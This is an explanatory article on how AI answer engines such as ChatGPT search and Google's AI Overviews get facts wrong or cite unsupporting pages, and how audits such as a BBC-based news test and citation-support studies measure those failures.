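# How AI answer engines fail and how each failure can be audited

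## What answer engines are and how they fail

An answer engine is an AI system that answers a question in its own words, usually after searching the web. A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of pages for the user to read, while an answer engine returns a few sentences or paragraphs, normally with links to the source pages. The best-known examples are chatbots with a search function, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places on some search results pages. Each is built on a large language model, a program that produces text based on patterns in a very large body of earlier text.

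The written answer saves time but hides most of the evidence, so a user who sees only the conclusion can't easily tell if it is wrong. Researchers, broadcasters and the systems' developers therefore run audits, which are planned tests of a system's answers against a stated standard.

### How many people use them

Google has the largest audience. In May 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI Overviews had 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, had about 1 billion, according to a wire report by Cai (2026). By late October he was saying that the separate Gemini app had 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

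Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry, who said that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months and that its search-like queries now came to about a fifth of Google's. The comparison with Google needs some caution because, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Verge's coverage, Fry counted only queries that triggered a web search, which excludes requests to define a term, and gave no source for the Google figure.

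In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and about four in ten used them to look for information. Six in ten said they read AI summaries in search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they had.

News is a much smaller use. In the same survey, 13% got news from chatbots. In a July poll of 1,690 US adults, Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), 19% did so often (4%) or sometimes (15%), and 61% never did. The difference between 13% and 19% probably comes more from the wording of the questions than from five months of growth. Internationally, Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 17% of the youngest age group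 did. Only 1% called AI their main source of news.

### From question to cited answer

An answer engine starts with the user's question, which may contain a mistake. For Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked six chatbots questions about that day's BBC News stories, then altered some of the questions so that each contained one false detail. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions, but between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes spotted the false detail and still failed to answer correctly, flagging 80% of the false details but answering only 55% of the altered questions correctly.

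The next step is deciding whether to search at all. A language model can answer without searching, using what it learned in training. This is fast and usually fine for the definition of a word, but an answer about a price, an office-holder or a court ruling can be out of date.

Google also chooses whether to show an AI Overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, or 13.7% overall. Google withholds Overviews on some sensitive topics without publishing its criteria, and the Reuters Institute notes that Google disables them for some breaking-news queries. An error rate for Overviews therefore covers only the queries for which Google chose to show one.

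If a search does run, the system must find the pages it will write from, a step called retrieval. ChatGPT probably relies heavily on Microsoft's Bing for this, along with OpenAI's own index, according to 凤凰网. Google uses its ranking system, but Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in its AI Overviews were absent from the first page of results for the same query.

Most of the wrong answers in the news test began with a retrieval problem. Of the 1,497 wrong answers that Stanford HAI describes, 38.8% came from a failure to find sufficiently relevant material. In another 32.7%, the chatbot found a page on the same theme with different facts and answered from that. Law and contracts also affect what a chatbot can retrieve. The BBC restricts scraping by AI companies, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet cited the BBC in none of its answers to questions based on BBC articles, while Grok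 4 cited it in 28.5%. Retrieval can also work as intended and still return a page that is false.

The model then writes the answer, combining the retrieved text with what it learned in training. In doing so it may change a number, merge two events, drop a qualifier such as "may" or fill a gap with something plausible. In the news test, chatbots that had retrieved the right source almost always extracted the right answer, but the test used multiple-choice questions about single details. When Suzgun and Zou ran a parallel check with free responses, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower.

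Citations come last. According to Xu and colleagues, Google intends readers to be able to trace every claim in an Overview to a retrieved page. To measure how often this works, the researchers split the Overviews into 98,020 atomic claims, each a single factual statement that a grader can check alone. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. Another 7.0% had no counterpart in the page text that the researchers' software collected, though a few of these may have had support in text the software missed.

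### Five ways to fail

A factual error is a false statement, whether or not its source supports it. To find one, an auditor needs a ground truth, the answer the auditor treats as correct.

An unsupported claim is one that the cited pages do not back. It may still be true, because the check compares the answer only with those pages.

Faithful repetition of a false source occurs when an answer accurately reproduces a false claim from its source. This is also a factual error, but it deserves its own name because a citation check won't catch it and a model that reads more carefully will repeat the falsehood more faithfully.

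Miscalibrated certainty is a mismatch between how sure a system sounds and how often it is right. Where a system attaches a number to its confidence, the definition of good calibration is exact:

P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

If a system states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 90 of them should be correct. If only 70 are, the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level. Words such as "certainly" and "possibly" also express confidence, but an auditor has to decide what number each one stands for.

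Systematic bias is a tendency across many answers to favour some views, sources or groups. It can occur even when every sentence is true. In the Stanford HAI test, chatbots answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more than any other domain, including every Hindi-language news outlet, though any one of those citations might be reasonable.

Truth and support are the two properties of an answer that people most often confuse. An answer is supported if its cited source backs it. A correct answer can link to a page that never mentions the matter, and a supported answer can be marked wrong. In the news test, auditors asked a chatbot what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The chatbot retrieved an English-language industry portal that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. The auditors marked this wrong because their ground truth was a BBC Hindi article that gave 7%. The audit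 did not independently check the share, so which figure is closer to the truth remains open.

A link to a reputable source is weak evidence that the source supports the claim. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of cited sources was largely independent of how well they supported the claims, so citing better sources would not by itself make an answer's claims match them.

### One invented answer

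Suppose someone asks an answer engine what is going on with the footbridge in Pellerby. The town, bridge, sources and answer below are invented.

> (1) The Pellerby footbridge opened in 1931 (source: council history page). (2) It is 84 metres long (source: council history page). (3) Inspectors found serious rust in nine of its twelve piers last autumn (source: Pellerby Gazette). (4) The bridge will certainly reopen in June (source: council notice). (5) Shopkeepers say the closure is ruining them (source: Pellerby Gazette).

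| Sentence | The facts behind it | Failure | Could a reader see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The history page has 1913, which is correct | Factual error, and unsupported | Yes, by opening the page |
| 2 | The page gives no length; the bridge really is 84 metres long | Unsupported but true | Yes, by opening the page, though its truth needs another source |
| 3 | The Gazette does have nine piers; the inspectors' report lists two | Faithful repetition of a false source | Only by finding the inspectors' report |
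| 4 | In the notice, June is a target | More certainty than the source allows | The strong wording, yes; a habit of overconfidence, no |
| 5 | The shopkeepers did say so; the answer omits the residents who had asked for the closure | Possibly bias | No |

If the bridge reopens in June, the fourth sentence will have been correct, but the engine may still be overconfident in general. The fifth sentence is even harder to assess. The engine may favour shopkeepers, critics of councils, or whatever the local paper put in its headline, or it may have had room for only one quotation. A single answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because bias and calibration are properties of many answers.

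Readers have to open the links to notice even the visible failures. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents always or often click through from AI to the underlying news source, against 19% from search engines. Only 9% of respondents in those markets use chatbots for news, so the 4% amounts to a little under half of those users. These figures are self-reported, and people may well overstate how often they check.

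Readers' impressions are a poor substitute for checking. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of the US adults who get news from chatbots said they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, and only 24% found it easy to tell what is true. The errors they notice are presumably on subjects they already know something about.

### What an audit needs

The questions used in an audit limit what its results can show. Suzgun and Zou based their questions on the day's news in six regional BBC services. Xu and colleagues took their queries from Google's public list of trending searches. The list reflects what is popular, but the rates they report imply that only about 8% of their queries were full questions. Their figure of 13.7% would be far higher for someone who usually types full questions into Google.

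The audit also needs a standard, which may be a ground truth, the text of the cited page, or a list of editorial criteria. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used editorial criteria in a study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Professional journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants. Their criteria included accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context. According to the Pew Research Center, 81% of the answers had some kind of problem and 45% had at least one significant one. The gap between that 45% and the roughly 12% of answers that were wrong in the BBC-based test doesn't show that chatbots improved, because the BBC-based test was multiple-choice and couldn't penalize answers for thin context.

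A person or a model must then apply the standard. Human graders can weigh context and tone, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Many auditors now use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Suzgun and Zou, for instance, had three language models sort the wrong answers by cause. Judge models also make mistakes, so their grades mean little until someone has compared them with careful human grades.

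Finally, an audit needs a large enough sample. An engine that gets one question in ten wrong will answer twenty questions without an error about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20, if the errors are independent). The sample also reflects a particular place and time. Xu and colleagues sent every query from one US location through a fresh browser with no search history, and they limit their findings to what Google shows in the United States. Tests for bias are even more demanding. Auditors often use paired tests, in which they compare the outputs for two inputs that differ in one feature, such as a party or a gender.

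The word "hallucination" causes particular confusion when people compare results, because sources use it differently. Google states that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", using the word to mean roughly the invention of material that no retrieved page contains. The EBU found major accuracy issues in a fifth of answers, and gives "hallucinated" and outdated information as examples. The testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates its "hallucination rate" from only the questions a model did not get right. The rate is the share of these that the model answered wrongly, instead of answering partly or abstaining (declining to answer, or admitting that it does not know). A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and the other 10 wrongly has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that answers 50 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains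 on 40, has a rate of 20%, although both models gave ten wrong answers.

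## News questions with known answers

The most direct way to look for factual errors is to ask the engine questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. Marking answers against a key takes little expert judgement, but a fixed set of questions becomes less useful as models learn the answers in training. Leading models can answer 62.5% of SimpleQA, a popular set of short factual questions, without internet access, according to *LiveNewsBench* (2026), by Zhang, McKeown and Muresan.

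Questions about the day's news avoid this problem, because a model has to search for the answers. The preprint *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind in full. Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, who co-wrote the preprint, also summarised the test for Stanford HAI.

### Writing and marking the questions

From 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers' software collected each day's top articles from six BBC regional services: US & Canada, Afrique (which publishes in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day for each service about details such as figures, times, places and named sources. One Hindi question asked for the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in Kanpur. Six chatbots each answered all 2,100 questions from the 14 days, giving 12,600 responses.

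Each question had five lettered options, so software could mark the answers. The researchers sent each question at about 3 pm local time in the region concerned, with the chatbot's own web search switched on, and asked the chatbot to reason, pick one letter and cite its sources. The chatbot didn't have to find the BBC article, since any source that led to the right option would do. But the wrong options were plausible, and a chatbot that found a different article on the same subject would typically pick one of them.

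| Accuracy (%) | US & Canada | Afrique | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
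| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 88.1 |

These scores are high compared with those on RealTimeQA, an earlier test built from weekly news quizzes, where the best systems scored roughly 60% in 2022. Still, a Gemini 3 Flash user would get an error about once in 22 questions, and a GPT-5 user about once in seven.

The order of the top models is less certain than the table suggests, because Gemini 3 Flash, which scored highest, also wrote the questions. Suzgun and colleagues estimate that any advantage this gave it over the other leading models was at most about one percentage point, but it led Grok 4 by only 0.6 points.

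### The Hindi gap

Every chatbot did worst on Hindi. The averages for French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of the English average, so the chatbots weren't generally worse in languages other than English.

The researchers blame search for the weaker results in Hindi. Their best evidence is a test with search turned off, in which the chatbots correctly answered 51% to 61% of the US & Canada questions and about 60% of the Hindi questions. The chatbots evidently understood the Hindi questions. With search on, GPT-5 gained 31 points in English but only 15 in Hindi.

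The citations support the same conclusion, though more weakly. English Wikipedia was the most cited source for Hindi questions, but only narrowly, with 3.1% of citations against 2.5% for the Hindustan Times, an English-language Indian paper, and 2.2% for the Hindi outlet Aaj Tak. Every query also came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the results, so someone asking in Delhi might get better answers.

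Part of the gap arises because BBC Hindi ran more local, transport and education stories, which were harder for the chatbots in every region. Comparing stories on the same topic narrows the gap, but Hindi still trailed on education stories alone.

Search may not be the whole explanation either. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) had eight models judge the same 1,500 claims in eight languages, so the subject matter was the same in each language. The models scored an average of 0.046 higher in English, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of true from false. The gap was widest for the two smallest models, at 0.116 and 0.130. All eight were likely far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the effect on a top chatbot is probably modest.

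### Retrieval errors and reasoning errors

Suzgun and colleagues had their three judge models sort the 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories. The two largest were the retrieval problems already described, retrieval failure (38.8%) and source divergence (32.7%). In source divergence, a chatbot answers from a page that covers the right subject but gives different details. In another 8.2% of wrong answers, the chatbot overrode its evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source.

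The question about Indian merchant mariners is a case of source divergence. GPT-5 found an English-language page that gave 10–12%, while the BBC gave 7%. The options were 5%, 7%, 10%, 12% and 15%, so the page's figure matched the options and nothing prompted GPT-5 to search further. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong" because they are consistent with the page the chatbot found.

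The two largest categories together make up 71.5% of errors, from which the researchers conclude that retrieval is the main problem and reasoning a minor one. Two of their own examples make this less clear. The preprint presents both as failures of retrieval and grounding, but in each case the search found the answer marked correct and the model chose another. When asked for the budget per episode of the Canadian series *Heated Rivalry*, Claude found two pages that put it below C$5 million, the correct answer, but chose C$3.6 million, apparently mistaking a US-dollar figure for a Canadian one. When asked about US tariff revenue, Gemini 3 Pro found the correct figure of $240 billion, given as an annual rate, but chose $320 billion.

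The sorting is also rough. All three judges agreed on the category for 54.5% of the errors. For 9.4%, each judge chose a different category, and a fixed order of priority determined which one was used. The researchers had not yet compared the judges' labels with human ones, and they treat the counts as approximate.

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, using a method that tests causes more directly. They check whether the model's search returned the evidence needed for the answer. If it did, they run the model again with only that evidence. If the model still fails, it can't interpret the evidence. If it succeeds, they put the other pages back, and a failure then means those pages distracted it. The causes assigned this way agreed closely with human checks.

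They applied this to the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. The main problem was reasoning after retrieval, mostly distraction by conflicting pages. In a related experiment, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% with only the right evidence and 64.6% with outdated pages added. With a mixture of outdated pages and pages that answered a slightly different question, it scored 55.6%.

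Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in definitions and questions. If a model finds a right page and a wrong one and relies on the wrong one, the error counts as distraction in the second study but may count as source divergence in the first. A village accident reported that morning may appear on only one or two pages, so the main difficulty is finding one. Facts that keep changing leave outdated pages behind, and some of Hu and colleagues' questions came from a set that experts had refined until leading models consistently failed. This matters to developers because a better search index would help with the accident but might do little for the changing fact.

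A model can also find the right page but not open it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on facts that had changed since its training. When Luna searched, it answered from the search snippets without opening a page 53.6% of the time. They then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same frozen search results. Answers based on snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

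A further experiment suggests that relying on search snippets instead of opening pages causes errors, although harder questions might also make both more common. Google's Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page itself, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the researchers gave it the page, it endorsed none.

### Questions with a false detail

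Suzgun and colleagues also tested questions with false premises. They took US & Canada questions from four days and altered one fact in each, giving 100 altered questions per model. They added a sixth option, such as "None of the above" or "Insufficient information to answer". They left out Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the alterations, and GPT-4o mini, whose scores were already low. The results are on their project page, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*.

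| | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Accuracy, altered questions | False details flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

One altered question falsely stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. It was his father, the civil-rights leader, who had died. GPT-5 chose "Jesse Louis Jackson" without pointing out the mistake. The answer marked correct was "None of the above".

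Grok 4 flagged fewer false details than Claude but answered far more questions correctly. It flagged nothing in at least 11 of its 70 correct answers. According to the researchers, Grok 4's search often found the true facts even when the model hadn't detected the false detail, while Claude often detected it but still chose a wrong option.

The scoring may also explain some of this. The Jackson question offered "Jesse Louis Burns", the father's birth name, as another option. A chatbot that pointed out the mix-up and then gave that name would have helped most users, but its answer would have been marked wrong. The preprint is also inconsistent about what counts as correct. Its text accepts either rejecting the premise or recovering the facts, but a chart caption defines a correct answer as abstaining. Some sensible replies may therefore have been marked wrong in the scores of 46% and 55%. GPT-5's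 score of 19% is much harder to excuse, since the model accepted the false detail 64% of the time and random guessing would score 16.7%.

A false detail in a question can mislead a model before it has read any sources, if the model includes that detail in its search query. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had held the job since 1 March. Luna searched PayPal's site for Chriss's name and the job title, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the false claim.

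Chatbots do better with well-known falsehoods. In August 2026, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, built 30 questions on propaganda from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the propaganda, but AI summaries above search results did worse, according to Huo (2026), *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the error, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. A search can find rebuttals of propaganda because journalists and fact-checkers write about it, whereas nobody publishes a correction of one user's mistake, such as confusing a father with a son.

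### What the scores leave out

Suzgun and colleagues ran their free-response check on the questions of 6 April, and average accuracy fell from 86.9% with answer options to about 71% without them. Background knowledge and elimination evidently help a lot with multiple choice, since even without search the chatbots had scored well above the 20% expected from guessing.

A question about gun licences in British Columbia shows how answer options can help a model. GPT-5 divided 357,053 licences by a population of 5,130,251 and got about 6.05 per 100, but the right quotient is 6.96. It then chose the option that looked closest, 6,240 per 100,000, which was the correct answer. Without the options, it would presumably have given its own figure and been marked wrong.

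The free-response score is biased in the other direction because the graders counted "I could not find" as wrong. Some of the 16-point drop therefore comes from abstentions, which are less harmful to a reader than false statements.

According to the preprint, the chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, but the project page shows Claude second with options and fourth without. The discrepancy is small, since Claude led the next two chatbots by only one question in 150 with options, but it's another reason not to read much into narrow leads. Gemini 3 Pro came first in both formats on a reduced set that left out Hindi, its weakest language.

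The BBC's limits on scraping are a larger concern. The three top scorers were also the only three chatbots that cited the BBC more than a handful of times. Grok 4 cited it most often, followed by Gemini 3 Flash (6.9% of responses) and Gemini 3 Pro (4.1%). Six chatbots are too few to establish a cause, but reading the publisher that supplied the answer key very likely helped. The preprint argues that the answers were available elsewhere, because the three chatbots that almost never cited the BBC still scored above 84%. However, only Claude and GPT-5 scored that high, while GPT-4o mini scored 69%.

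The answer key also had faults. The researchers corrected four questions but left others that they considered arguable. The BBC reported that *Dawson's Creek* averaged "about six million viewers". Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from season-by-season ratings and was marked wrong for answering five million. For Bad Bunny's Super Bowl half-time show, the key used the BBC's figure of 125 million viewers. Gemini 3 Pro answered 135 million, but it had also found Nielsen figures of 128.2 million for the show and 124.9 million for the game, which suggests that the BBC had used the audience for the game.

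It is hard to say how common such faults are. When Zhang and colleagues built a similar news test, a human checker rejected about 15% of the machine-written questions that had passed every automatic check. The BBC-based answer key can't be wrong that often, because at least one chatbot scored 95%. But Gemini 3 Flash missed only about 90 of 2,100 questions, so a few dozen doubtful answers in the key would account for a large part of its error rate. The researchers had no time to test people on the same questions, so there is no human score for comparison.

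The test also accessed the models through APIs, the connections that software developers use, while most people use an app or website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that scores were 3.4 points higher on average through APIs. Their comparison didn't use web search, so the difference for news questions could be larger or smaller.

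### Tests of newer models

Newer models have replaced most of these chatbots, and later tests have had mixed results, though none repeats the same-day BBC design. In the study by Walters and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 93.5% of open questions about recently changed facts correctly, leaving out abstentions, against 23.3% without search. This looks like real progress on the 71% from April, since the model had no options to choose from. However, many of the facts were easy to look up, such as a footballer's current club, which is usually in the first line of his Wikipedia page.

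Harder questions still produce many errors. On the fast-changing facts collected by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 70.1%. In *LiveSearch* (2026), six models using general web search scored between 70.9% and 76.7% on financial questions. Rankings also differ between tests. Grok 4 came second in the BBC-based test, but in *NewsBench* (2026), which used the model versions of May 2026, Grok had the lowest pass rate for factual accuracy of four chatbots, at 57.1%.

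Anyone who repeats these tests has to keep the answer key up to date. Of the faulty reference answers that Hu and colleagues found, 76% had become wrong because the facts had changed. In finance, answers go out of date within days, and 70% of those in *LiveSearch* changed over three consecutive days. *LiveSearch* stores each question with a short program that looks up the current answer in professional financial data, so the key changes daily without any change to the question's wording.

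## Whether cited pages support Google's AI Overviews

The BBC-based test scored only the final choice of answer. An AI Overview usually makes several claims and links to several pages, so an auditor can also check whether those pages support each claim. Two teams did this in early 2026. Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, including models that check other models, found that the cited pages did not support 33% of claims. Xu and colleagues put the figure at 11.0%.

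An unsupported claim can be true, so neither number is an error rate. Still, a threefold gap for one product, measured within about two months, needs explaining.

### Earlier citation audits

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures for this kind of audit. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they follow. An engine could raise its recall by citing hundreds of pages after every sentence, but this would sharply lower its precision.

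Human annotators applied both measures to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, using 1,450 queries. Recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. Liu and colleagues set a strict standard, wanting a source even for statements as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". They also found that answers people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. They attribute this to some engines copying text from the cited pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

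In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested a narrower task, identifying a news article from an excerpt. For CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, its researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and 154 of the citations in Grok 3's 200 responses led to error pages. An ordinary Google search would have found each article in the first three results. But few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation, and the test shows little about whether a cited page supports an answer.

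### Oumi's audit for The New York Times

Oumi ran its audit at the newspaper's request, with questions from SimpleQA, a set OpenAI built to test what models know without searching. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), one person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered the question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if the two answers agreed. OpenAI also required at least one of four answers from its own models to be wrong. This left 4,326 hard questions with one short answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

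*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi tested the overviews. Software entered each question into Google, took a screenshot of any AI Overview and converted it to text. It also collected the cited passages, because most links in an AI Overview point to a particular passage on a page. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer. Oumi's judge model, HallOumi++, then checked each sentence of the overview against the cited passages.

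The Times article, syndicated in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, compares results from October 2025 and February 2026. Between those dates, Google moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The article reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers that their sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

The second comparison is based on far fewer than 4,326 searches. Oumi could judge support only where every citation pointed to a passage that its software could find. For Gemini 3 that left 1,609 overviews, which Webb divides as follows:

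- 630 (39%) were correct and fully supported.
- 842 (52%) were correct but had at least one unsupported claim.
- The other 9% were incorrect.

By these counts, 57% of the correct answers had an unsupported claim, close to the published 56%. But the comparison with Gemini 2 covers only the 158 questions that gave usable overviews in both rounds. Also, the 37% and 56% in Webb's breakdown are shares of all the answers, not just the correct ones. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The rise is probably real for these questions, since the sampling error on 158 questions is only about 11 points either way. It is much less certain that the rise holds for AI Overviews in general.

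The 1,609 overviews contained 4,876 claims, and the cited passages supported 67% of those claims. They supported about half the claims in incorrect overviews and roughly two-thirds in correct ones, so support was only a weak sign that an overview was correct.

The Times article describes some wrong answers that came with relevant links. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. It cited a Facebook page that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. For a question about Yo-Yo Ma, Google cited the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists him as an inductee, but said there was no record of his induction.

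The article also estimates that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The estimate appears to apply the error rate to all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, as if each one produced an AI Overview. If only 13.7% of searches did, the rate Xu and colleagues measured for trending queries, the total would be nearer 7 million an hour. Even this lower figure assumes that overviews fail as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA.

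### Google's objections and Oumi's reply

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes". He said that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for.

SimpleQA contains some wrong answers. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the set was faulty, mostly because a question was ambiguous or reputable sources conflicted. If AI Overviews was marked wrong on every faulty question, correcting for them would remove a third of its 9% error rate. It wouldn't change the claim-level figure of 67%, because HallOumi++ compared claims with the cited passages without using SimpleQA's answers.

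Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions that its own researchers selected and corrected. According to *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), they removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about the founding of Colombian municipalities), dropped or corrected questions whose sources conflicted, and set an acceptable range for most numerical answers.

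Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% on the two sets. The scores are that close because two changes to the test nearly cancelled out, so they don't show that the faults in SimpleQA are harmless. Haas and colleagues explain that correcting the questions made the test easier, and that they then made it harder again by discarding questions that all the leading models got right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 during the corrections and fell to 55.6 after those questions were removed.

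Haas and colleagues also report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as search. This makes 91% less impressive than it sounds for a product built on search, even allowing for faults in the original set. The Times compares Oumi's result with a Google test in which Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time. That figure matches the 72.1% accuracy that Google DeepMind (2025) published for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified. The benchmark tests a model's memory, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate AI Overviews are. Models' memories have also improved, and the research group Epoch AI lists a top score of 94% on SimpleQA Verified.

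Adriance's complaint about unrepresentative searches is harder to answer. Very few people ask Google when Tipacoque, Colombia, became a municipality, and OpenAI chose the questions because a model had failed on them. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that Oumi didn't test whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results.

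Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. Webb's post advertises the company's platform, on which customers can build checkers like HallOumi, and a high rate of unsupported claims is good publicity for it. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't repeat the check because Oumi has not released HallOumi++. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, published their code and data.

### How Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims

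Trending searches are closer to what people type, although about half of the queries in this audit were about sport. Each day for 40 days, the researchers' software exported Google's US trending queries in 19 categories and searched for them. It located each AI Overview by its icon, because Google often changes the code of its results page, then clicked "Show more" and saved the full text and links. It collected 7,583 overviews, with a median of eight links each.

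The software then downloaded the cited pages and stripped out menus and footers. It skipped Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and other social platforms, which often require a login and block automated visitors. For 262 paywalled pages, it kept only the visible part, usually the headline and opening paragraphs.

Next, xAI's model Grok 4.1 Fast split each overview into atomic claims. Its instructions were to put one fact in each claim, replace pronouns with names, and leave out opinions and advice. For example, it split the first sentence of an overview of the 2026 NFL Draft into one claim about the dates and city and another about the two venues. The whole overview became 13 claims, the average across the study.

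Finally, the same model received the claims and the text of every page the overview cited, and gave each claim one of five labels.

| Label | Claim in the AI Overview | What the cited pages had | Share of claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar, for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same fact | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 pm | That finishing time for the 2025 ceremony, and a typical running time | 4.4% |
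| Ambiguous | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* is from 2024 | 2023 on one page and 2024 on another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon | The spacecraft loops around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS | 7.0% |

The researchers count the first two labels as supported and the other three as unsupported, which gives the 11.0%. Counting "vague" as supported is generous, as the Oscars example shows. If it counted as unsupported, the unsupported share would be 15.4%.

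The audit is also lenient because it passed a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. Liu and colleagues had compared each sentence only with its own citations, which is closer to what a reader does when opening a link.

A claim missing from the cited pages isn't necessarily invented. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checked chatbots' claims against all the pages their searches had returned. Some claims were supported only by a page that the chatbot had found but not cited. Others weren't supported by any of the pages and may have come from training. Nobody outside Google can make this distinction for AI Overviews, because Google doesn't show which other pages the model received.

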